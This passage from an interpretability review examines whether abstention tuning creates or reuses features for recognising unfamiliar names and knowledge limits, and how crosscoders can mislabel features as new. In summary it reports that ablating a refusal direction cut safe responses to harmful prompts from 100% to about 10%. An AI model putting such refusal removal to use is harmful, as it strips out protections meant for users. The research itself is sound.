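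The weight edit removes the direction at every layer and token, so it doesn't show that the signal at the name is what matters. It also removes any unrelated information that shares the direction. The researchers compared the steering with ten random latents but reported no such control for the weight edit. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-name direction did not reduce refusals.

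### What the direction does to recall

The unknown-name direction also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes include one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues steered at the last token of the name and measured the change in attention to the name. The unknown-name direction reduced attention, even for names the model knew, and the known-name direction increased it. For the Gemma models they used a coefficient of 100, at most a quarter of the strength in the refusal experiment. They compared these effects with those of ten random latents in each model. The known-name latent had a significantly larger effect than all ten in both Gemma models and than seven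 in Llama. For the top unknown-name latent, the count was nine in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the count for the second-best latent was nine.

This suggests two routes from an unfamiliar name to a refusal. Chat training may have connected the unknown-name direction directly to abstention. Or the direction may block recall, as it apparently already did in the pretrained model, and chat training may have taught the model to decline when no attribute reaches the end of the prompt. The weight edit should reduce refusals in either case. Both routes involve a changed readout, of the unknown-name direction in the first and of whether an attribute arrived in the second.

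### How far this supports reuse

Ferrando and colleagues measured separation scores in the pretrained models and refusal rates in the chat models, so we don't know whether the latents separate known from unknown names better after chat training than before. Training may have strengthened the signal, changed how the model uses it, or only made the model more likely to refuse overall. The refusal rates for Gemma also cover only unknown names, so we can't tell from them whether steering made the model better at choosing when to refuse. In one example, steering with the unknown-name latent made the model refuse a question about a well-known player.

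The results make it unlikely that chat training had to create a signal for unfamiliar names, but it may still have created other signals. The weight edit greatly reduced refusals without eliminating them, and whatever produced the remaining refusals could have existed before chat training or been created by it.

Recognising a name is also different from knowing the fact in question. Under the labelling rule, a film counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it is wrong about several others. A token's activation also depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a prompt gives a film's title first, the activation at the title is the same whether the prompt then asks for the director or the film's length. The signal at that token therefore cannot reflect whether the model knows the particular fact the prompt asks for.

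Ferrando and colleagues state in their conference abstract that models "can have self-knowledge", but these measurements support the narrower claim that the models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. That distinction may be enough for abstention tuning to work well on invented people, but it would not help a model decline a hard question about a famous person.

### Declining by default

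*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a related account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. It traces which internal features activate or suppress one another on individual prompts. Features that represent the assistant's role in a conversation activate features for being unable to answer, so the model declines by default. Names in general also activate features for an unknown name. When the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for that person suppress the default and the model answers.

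In a simplified form, the abstention score is

$$s = b - c\,k,$$

where $b$ is the default tendency to decline, $k$ is the strength of the known-entity features, and $c$ is how strongly they suppress the default. The model answers when $k$ exceeds $b/c$. On this account, a model doesn't need an active signal of ignorance, because it declines whenever evidence of familiarity is missing.

The account also explains some invented answers. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited them with a paper they had not written. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model's familiarity with the name, which led it to act as if it could name a paper. They leave open whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess from the names in the question.

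The dependence on the assistant's role suggests that chat training built the default, perhaps on top of familiarity features from pretraining. However, Lindsey and colleagues did not compare the finished chat model with an earlier checkpoint. Their findings on harmful requests also give a reason to think the features for being unable to answer might be new. Claude has a general feature for harmful requests that is active mainly in conversations. It combines features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly on text like that used in pretraining. The researchers infer that fine-tuning formed the general feature out of these older concepts. If the features for being unable to answer arose the same way, abstention would depend on both old and new features.

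The default account doesn't fully fit the Gemma and Llama results. If known-entity features suppress a standing tendency to decline, adding the known-name direction should make refusals much rarer, but it had little effect in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may differ, or a general direction for familiar names may not substitute well for the features of a specific person.

### Why an abstention direction need not be a knowledge signal

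Ferrando and colleagues started from what the model knew and then tested whether it affected refusals. A more common method compares average activations on questions the model should decline with those on questions it should answer. In a chat model, the resulting direction can mix several things:

$$\bar h_{\text{unknown}} - \bar h_{\text{known}} = \delta_k w_k + \delta_r w_r + e.$$

Here $w_k$ is the direction of the knowledge-awareness signal, and $w_r$ is a direction for being about to decline. The two $\delta$ values are the average differences along these directions, and $e$ is every other difference, such as wording. Adding the whole vector may increase abstention through $w_r$ alone, so successful steering doesn't show that the vector contains any information about what the model knows.

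Itai and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-4B, a chat model they did not train. They derived the vector from pairs of questions that differed only in whether a name was real or invented. They built similar pairs for two other reasons to abstain. For ambiguity, they removed a detail that identifies a single answer, such as the year of a *Casino Royale* film. For harm, they replaced the action in a request, so a request for instructions on picking a lock became one for instructions on planning meals.

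When each of the three directions was tested on 128 other pairs, adding it in the middle layers generally increased abstention and subtracting it reduced abstention. Directions from unmatched datasets had smaller effects, and random directions had no systematic effect.

Each direction also affected abstention for at least one of the other reasons. Steering with the ignorance or harm direction changed behaviour on all three kinds of question, while the ambiguity direction changed it on ignorance questions but not harm questions. Subtracting the harm direction on a question about an invented film character made the model stop expressing uncertainty and make up an actress who had played her. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between ignorance and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions in a space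 of this size typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap in an experiment that included abstention tuning. They trained three chat models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, then trained them further on a dataset about when to refuse for safety reasons. They compared the models before and after training on 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a request the model could not answer, a harmful or sensitive request, and an acceptable version of each.

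The table gives values before and after the two rounds of training, at the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar. The last two columns show how accurately linear probes separated unanswerable requests from their answerable versions (chance is 50%). The researchers trained separate probes on each checkpoint.

| Chat model | Cosine similarity of ignorance and harm directions | Probe trained on ignorance (%) | Probe trained on harm (%) |
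|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 94.7 → 96.0 | 84.7 → 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 → 0.70 | 96.2 → 95.6 | 85.9 → 86.3 |

A probe trained only to separate harmful or sensitive requests from benign ones could identify unanswerable requests with 80% to 86% accuracy. It had seen no examples of ignorance, so it probably relied on something common to both kinds of refusal. Someone who trained a probe on the unanswerable requests and got a similar accuracy could easily mistake this common signal for knowledge awareness. Probes trained on ignorance were much less accurate at identifying harmful requests (58% to 63%), which suggests that they also used information specific to ignorance or to invented names.

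Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part common to both kinds of refusal and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, which they take as evidence that it dominates. But this length equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity, so it is not additional evidence. Two unrelated directions, with $c = 0$, would still have a common part of length 0.71.

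The similarities probably differ so much (0.19 versus at least 0.7) because the two groups chose their prompts and layers differently. Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six models refused the two problem requests and answered the two acceptable ones. They therefore computed each direction by comparing prompts that lead to a refusal with prompts that lead to an answer, which should increase the component along $w_r$. They also report the similarity at the layer where it is highest. Itai and colleagues did not select questions by the model's behaviour. Their main experiments also let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, so the decision to abstain may not yet have formed at the end of the prompt.

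The selection also limits what the before-and-after figures show about abstention tuning. The test used only prompts on which both checkpoints of each model behaved correctly, so it excluded the questions on which training had changed the answer. The nearly constant probe accuracy is consistent with reuse of an existing signal, but also with a new signal that matters only for the excluded questions.

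One way to separate knowledge from the decision to decline is to look only at questions the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues did this with Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model from Google. They removed every refusal and searched for latents that differed between correct and wrong answers just before the answer began. The best latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.73, and it cannot simply reflect a refusal because the refusals had been removed. It also fires on news text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. However, both the data and the SAE came from a chat model, so the latent may not have existed before chat training.

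### Can an SAE from the pretrained model describe the chat model?

The Gemma 2 result depends on latents from the pretrained model keeping their meaning after chat training. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained one SAE on a pretrained model and another on its chat version, then used both on the chat model. They replaced the activations in a middle layer with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. If $L$ is the prediction loss, the share recovered is

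$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. All the results below are for ordinary text, not conversations, and concern general chat training.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Pretrained model | 98.9% | 60.9% |
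| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Pretrained model | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Chat model | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Pretrained model | 25.3% | −1,499% |

For Mistral and Qwen, the pretrained model's SAE preserved predictions about as well as the chat model's own SAE, but it explained less of the variance. For the first-generation Gemma 2B it failed, with an error about sixteen times the variance of the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between that model's pretrained and chat weights.

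They also note two reasons for caution about the successes. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The figures also exclude some tokens, under 1%, that had extremely large activation norms and that the SAEs reconstructed badly. Training the SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model largely fixed these reconstructions for Mistral.

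*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six pairs of pretrained and chat models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the pretrained model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the kind of text rather than from chat training. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, comparing a pretrained Qwen model with its chat version would not isolate what chat training adds.

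They propose that chat training mainly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. To test this, they selected tokens on which the two checkpoints' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. Each SAE activated 100 latents per token, and about 18 to 67 of these were the same for both checkpoints (a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.5). The SAE's error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the size of the difference between the checkpoints.

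The second result supports reuse more strongly than the first. The researchers chose tokens whose activations differed, so we would expect different latents to be active. The reconstruction result shows that the old dictionary captures much of what changed, although the error of 0.3 to 0.7 may include changes it cannot represent.

Their causal test concerned refusals of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B. They found the 64 latents that responded most to harmful prompts in each checkpoint and used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Only 5 latents were in both sets. The approximation from the set chosen from the chat model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true direction. Removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, which matched the effect of removing the true direction. The approximation from the pretrained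 model's set had a similarity of only 0.34, and removing it left about 70% of responses safe.

So chat training seems to have changed which existing latents respond to harmful requests. But part of the difference may come from formatting, because Galichin and colleagues gave the chat model its usual conversation format and the pretrained model plain text. With a similarity of 0.51, the old latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. That quarter was enough to control refusals, but the rest could contain other old features, new ones, or both.

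Average reconstruction scores are also insensitive to rare features. The unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on about 0.5% of tokens. If abstention tuning created an equally rare feature that made up a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it fired, an SAE that missed it would lose only 0.05% of the total variance, far less than the losses in these experiments.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a real example of this problem. SAEs trained on pretrained Gemma had similar effects on the chat model's predictions before and after further training on chat data. But their reconstruction of the direction for refusing harmful requests had a cosine similarity to the original direction of 0.86 before the further training and 0.98 after it. The part missing from the earlier SAEs is not necessarily a new feature, because rotation of an existing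 direction could also lower the similarity. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turns by 17° to 35° between pretrained models and their successors. A 30° turn alone would reduce the similarity to 0.87.

An SAE trained only on the pretrained model gets no training signal to learn a latent for a concept that appears later, so a new concept would show up mainly as reconstruction error. This biases the method towards finding that existing features are reused. A crosscoder can give a new concept its own latent, and Minder and colleagues note that earlier work with crosscoders found concepts with no direction in the base model.

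## How a crosscoder labels a feature as new, and when the label is wrong

Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024). They trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand latents belonged almost entirely to the chat model, and a similar number to the base model. The first group could be features that fine-tuning created. However, the researchers described the work as preliminary and found that most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. The comparison also covered all of Claude's fine-tuning, so these latents may have nothing to do with abstention.

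Minder and colleagues later trained a crosscoder with the same kind of loss on Gemma 2 2B. About two thirds of the latents that looked new represented concepts that the pretrained model also had. They were mislabelled because of the way the loss penalises latents.

### The loss and the labels

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and record the activations $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{tuned}}$ at the same layer and token. A single encoder combines them:

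$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h_{\text{tuned}} + b_j\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent therefore has one activation for both checkpoints. Two decoders use these activations to build the reconstructions $\hat h_{\text{base}}$ and $\hat h_{\text{tuned}}$, one with the directions $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and the other with $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$. Training minimises

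$$\lVert h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{tuned}} - \hat h_{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert\right).$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on each latent's activation, weighted by the sum of the latent's two norms.

Nothing in this loss marks a latent as old or new. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes, standard crosscoders leave that label to a comparison of decoder norms after training. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference,

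$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right),$$

which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for equal norms.

| Label | Range of $\Delta$ | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | The tuned direction is at most a fifth as long as the base direction |
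| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | The shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the other |
| Tuned-only | 0.9 to 1 | The base direction is at most a fifth as long as the tuned direction |

A latent labeled "tuned-only" may therefore keep some of its base direction. The ranges also have gaps between them. If abstention tuning doubled the strength of an existing knowledge-awareness signal, for example, its latent would have a $\Delta$ of 0.75 and get no label.

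### Complete shrinkage

The penalty can remove a base direction that the base checkpoint uses, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept along the same unit vector, with strength 1 in the tuned checkpoint and 0.2 in the base checkpoint. Let the latent's activation be 1 and $\mu$ be 0.5. Fixing the activation doesn't make the example less general, because doubling it and halving both directions would leave the loss unchanged.

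For a concept of strength $s$, training chooses the decoder norm $n$ that minimises

$$(s - n)^2 + 0.5\,n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \max(0,\ s - 0.25).$$

The tuned direction gets a norm of 0.75. The base direction gets a norm of zero, because lengthening it from zero would reduce the squared error at a rate of only 0.4 per unit of length while increasing the penalty at a rate of 0.5. The norm difference is therefore 1, and the latent appears to have no counterpart in the base checkpoint.

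Here the true strengths would already have given a $\Delta$ of 0.9, just inside the tuned-only range. The distortion is worse for weak concepts. If a concept has a strength of 0.3 after tuning and 0.2 before, the norms become 0.05 and 0. The latent again gets a $\Delta$ of 1, although the concept is only one and a half times as strong after tuning.

The penalty could instead use the length of the two directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2}$. In the first example, the norms would then be about 0.75 and 0.15, which preserves the five-to-one ratio. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint norm doesn't produce exclusive latents, whereas adding the norms separately encourages them. The separate sum makes exclusive latents easy to find, but it also makes some of them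 false.

### Latent decoupling

A second error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both checkpoints. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in each and fires on the same inputs. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent whose norms are both 0.75, or with two latents that fire together, one with only a tuned direction and the other with only a base direction. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, $0.5 \times (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75$. If training produces the pair, one of the two latents looks tuned-only even though fine-tuning did not change the concept.

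Splitting a concept into one latent per checkpoint can also reduce the number of latents the dictionary needs. Suppose tuning makes the concept fire on some new inputs and stop firing on some old ones. An accurate dictionary needs three latents: one for inputs where the concept fires in both checkpoints, one for inputs where it fires only before tuning, and one for inputs where it fires only after. Two latents, one per checkpoint, achieve the same loss. The tuned-only label would then be correct on the new inputs and wrong on the inputs where the concept fires in both checkpoints.

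### Testing the label with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both errors. The method measures how much of a latent's tuned direction is present in each checkpoint. For a set of target vectors $y_i$, it finds the multiplier $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert \gamma f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - y_i \right\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives

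$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot y_i\right)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

If the latent is either on (1) or off (0) and its direction has length 1, $\gamma$ is the average amount of that direction in the targets on inputs where the latent is on. The ratio $\nu$ is the base checkpoint's $\gamma$ divided by the tuned checkpoint's. A value near 0 means the base checkpoint has almost nothing along the direction when the latent is on, and a value near 1 means both checkpoints have about the same amount.

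The error the ratio detects depends on the target. The ratio measures how specific the latent is overall if the targets are the raw activations. If the targets are the crosscoder's reconstructions, a high ratio points to decoupling, because other latents must be rebuilding the concept in the base checkpoint. If the targets are the reconstruction errors, a high ratio points to shrinkage, because the base activation contains something along the latent's direction that the reconstruction lacks.

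In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.2, the overall ratio is 0.2, not the zero that the decoder norms suggest. The error ratio depends on how one defines the error. If the error is what the full reconstruction misses, the base error is 0.2 and the tuned error is the 0.25 that the penalty removed, so the ratio is 0.8. Minder and colleagues first leave the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction, which makes the tuned error the full 1 and the ratio 0.2. A concept truly absent from the base checkpoint gives zero under either definition.

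The table uses their definition, with the same penalty throughout. All five latents are those with a tuned direction.

| Concept's strength in tuned and base checkpoints | $\Delta$ | Overall ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.2 (shrinkage) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 (shrinkage) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 1, split into two latents (decoupling) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
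| 1 and 1, one shared latent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows have the same norm difference but different scaling ratios. For real crosscoders, Minder and colleagues accept a tuned-only latent as specific to the chat model if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The reconstruction limit has to be generous because latent directions overlap, so even a new latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero.

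### What latent scaling found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared pretrained Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 of 26, on a mixture of web text and conversations. The chat version had received general chat training, which was only partly abstention tuning. They trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token.

One crosscoder used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents rather than their total activation. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK ranks the values of $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert)$, keeps the largest $100n$ and sets the rest to zero. Because it does not penalize longer directions, the base direction in the shrinkage example would keep its norm of 0.2. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept uses two of the available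 places where a shared latent would use one.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 tuned-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a label counts as false if the latent's scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Tuned model | Training under study | Tuned-only, L1 | False labels, L1 | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False labels, BatchTopK |
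|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | General chat training | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | General chat training | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | General chat training | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B | Medical fine-tuning of a chat model | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

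Both errors occurred in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma. Some tuned-only latents had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, a sign of decoupling. In 109 pairs of one tuned-only and one base-only latent, the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In an L1 crosscoder that another group trained on the same two models, about 18% of tuned-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents.

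Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of latents from the two crosscoders, taking the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$. The BatchTopK crosscoder had more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder at every limit they tried on the scaling ratios. With a limit of 0.2, it had 301 and the L1 crosscoder had 13. With a limit of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm difference also tracked the scaling ratios reasonably well, with correlations in absolute value of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. The L1 crosscoder's norm difference was much less informative. For example, one L1 latent that fires on requests beyond the model's knowledge or capabilities had the 36th-lowest error ratio in absolute value among the tuned-only latents, but ranked only 2,598th by norm difference.

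BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each checkpoint. BatchTopK selects it over a tuned-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one checkpoint, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. When they selected latents separately for each checkpoint to remove this bias, they got more tuned-only latents and more decoupling, but no more truly chat-specific latents.

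The limited number of latents also affects which new concepts a crosscoder can find. In L1 crosscoders trained on smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the pattern with synthetic data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. They think this happens because an exclusive latent helps reconstruct only one checkpoint, so it has to fire more often to be as useful as a shared one. A new feature for a rare situation, such as a question about an obscure person, might therefore share a latent with unrelated features or get none at all.

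This is a particular concern for abstention tuning on its own, which is a much smaller change than general chat training. The changes in the medical and reasoning models are closer to it in scale, and BatchTopK found no tuned-only latents in either. In the medical model, however, 13 latents had scaling ratios below 0.2 even though none passed the norm cut-off, so the lack of tuned-only latents doesn't mean nothing changed. BatchTopK remains a common starting point for newer designs, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which uses it to avoid shrinkage and decoupling.

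### Do the new latents explain the new behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting its answers. To test this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. They ran a conversation through pretrained Gemma up to layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

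They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's on 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A useful set of latents should make it lower than it is with the unmodified pretrained activation.

Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the pretrained activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens, the first nine scored. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they captured a similar amount of the change in behaviour.

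The two crosscoders differed in which latents reduced the divergence most. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents into halves by norm difference. On the early tokens, the half with the larger differences reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves reduced it equally over full responses, and the half with the smaller differences reduced it more on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by their scaling ratios instead identified the more important ones.

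The formula may explain part of the contrast between the BatchTopK halves. When a latent also has a base direction, $h_{\text{base}}$ already contains $f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}$, so adding the full tuned contribution counts some of it twice. This double counting affects latents with smaller norm differences most and could make them look less useful than they are.

The 134 tuned-only latents also make up less than a tenth of the half that produced the 50% reduction, so they can't account for it alone. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Using only the crosscoder latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 recovered about 10% to 20% of the gap between the hybrid and the chat model, compared with 60% for the full reconstruction. Most of the behaviour change that the crosscoder captured therefore seems to come from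 latents that both models share but whose directions differ in length or angle. This supports the view that chat training mainly modifies existing features.

However, the crosscoder misses much of the change. When Dumas and colleagues transferred only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, they also recovered about 60% of the gap. The two figures can sum to more than 100% because the effects on output probabilities are not additive. The unreconstructed part could contain new features, old ones or both.

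On the early tokens, the unreconstructed part did less than half as well as the reconstruction. This is encouraging for research on abstention because a model usually declines in its opening words. But the 512 conversations were general requests, and Minder and colleagues did not measure abstentions separately.

### The latents for false information and knowledge boundaries

Several of the 134 tuned-only BatchTopK latents seem relevant to knowledge awareness. Minder and colleagues interpreted each one by reading text that activated it at different strengths, forming a hypothesis and testing it on prompts they wrote. The last column gives the share of each latent's activations that fall on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

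| Description | Fires on | $\Delta$ | Reconstruction ratio | On template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information, first latent | Incorrect statements by the user | 0.930 | 0.33 | 16% |
| False information, second latent | Incorrect statements, more strongly on template tokens | 0.953 | 0.22 | 48% |
| Missing information | Requests that leave out something the model needs | 0.949 | 0.38 | 25% |
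| Knowledge boundaries | Requests for information the model cannot access | 0.945 | 0.25 | 39% |

The first false-information latent had an activation of 48 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on a statement that it is in Paris. A model can only make this distinction if it has learned where the Eiffel Tower is. The latent therefore indicates a conflict with what the model has learned rather than a lack of knowledge.

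The knowledge-boundaries latent fired on questions about the current price of gold and how the Giants had played the day before, but not on questions about what determines the price of gold or who the Giants are. The questions in each pair share a topic and most of their words, so the latent isn't responding simply to gold or baseball. Both questions it fired on require up-to-date information. The published examples don't show whether it also fires on questions about old but obscure facts, which are the more typical target of abstention tuning.

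The L1 latent for requests beyond the model's knowledge or capabilities is broader, with examples that include up-to-date information, invented subjects and things the model cannot do. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.24 and its error ratio is 0.04, so it passes both tests despite coming from the less reliable crosscoder. About 93% of its activations fall on template tokens.

None of these latents is completely absent from the pretrained model's reconstruction. When the knowledge-boundaries latent fires, the pretrained model's component along the tuned direction is about a quarter the size of the chat model's. This could come from unrelated latents with overlapping directions, as Minder and colleagues would expect even for a new concept, or it could be a weak early form of the same signal.

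The causal evidence for individual latents is limited. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of them, both related to refusals on ethical grounds, and asked it how to make cheese. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model first refused to give instructions, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it first warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then talked about making cheese.

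They report no such test for the false-information or knowledge-boundaries latents. The hybrid-model test included those latents in large sets, so it shows that the sets matter but not what each latent does. Removing the knowledge-boundaries latent might make the model invent a gold price, or it might have no effect.

### Why new latents fire on template tokens

About 40% of the tuned-only BatchTopK latents fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Chat training gives these tokens their role in a conversation, so we should expect the checkpoints to differ at these positions.

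Template tokens also matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's full activation at template tokens and the pretrained model's activation everywhere else. It matched the chat model's output as closely as, or slightly more closely than, a hybrid that used the more chat-specific half of the latents. Its KL divergence from the chat model was 0.24 over full responses and 0.51 over the early tokens.

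If chat training only made the model copy an existing knowledge signal from a name to the marker that ends the user's message, a crosscoder could represent the copy with a tuned-only latent, and latent scaling would confirm the label. The label would be correct for that position but misleading about the model as a whole, because training would have created only a new route for an existing signal.

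The template may also affect how many latents look new. In the other group's L1 crosscoder, 1.6% of latents were tuned-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest the difference could arise because the other group's training conversations did not use Gemma's official template, or because its dictionary was smaller.

### New concepts and new firing patterns

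Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing concept that now fires in different situations.

Latent scaling uses only the inputs on which the latent fires, so a low ratio shows that the pretrained model mostly lacked the signal on those inputs, not that it lacked the concept. Suppose a tuned-only latent fires on 1,000 inputs, and the pretrained model has the same concept, at the same strength, on 50 of them. The overall ratio is 0.05, which suggests that the concept is new. But the pretrained model could use the same direction on 10,000 other inputs where this latent doesn't fire, and the ratio would not change.

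Mishra-Sharma and colleagues demonstrated the effect with synthetic activations. They drew the features of two artificial models from a common pool and varied how often each feature fired in both models at once. The crosscoder learned exclusive latents for features that rarely fired in both at once, in similar numbers for each model, even though both models had all of these features. Dumas and colleagues likewise say that a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for old features that the chat model reuses in new contexts.

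There is also evidence of this in Gemma. In 60% of the 109 pairs of nearly parallel latents in the L1 crosscoder, the two latents fired mainly on different inputs, and in some pairs they almost never fired strongly together. Minder and colleagues infer that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

The BatchTopK crosscoder gives some evidence against reuse. None of its tuned-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose $\Delta$ was below 0.6. If chat training had taken over an old direction unchanged, and the crosscoder still had a separate latent for the old use, such a pair should exist. But the threshold may be too strict, because only 61% of the crosscoder's shared latents had a similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models. A reused concept could easily fall below 0.9 after a modest rotation.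 The search would also miss a new latent that combines several old ones.

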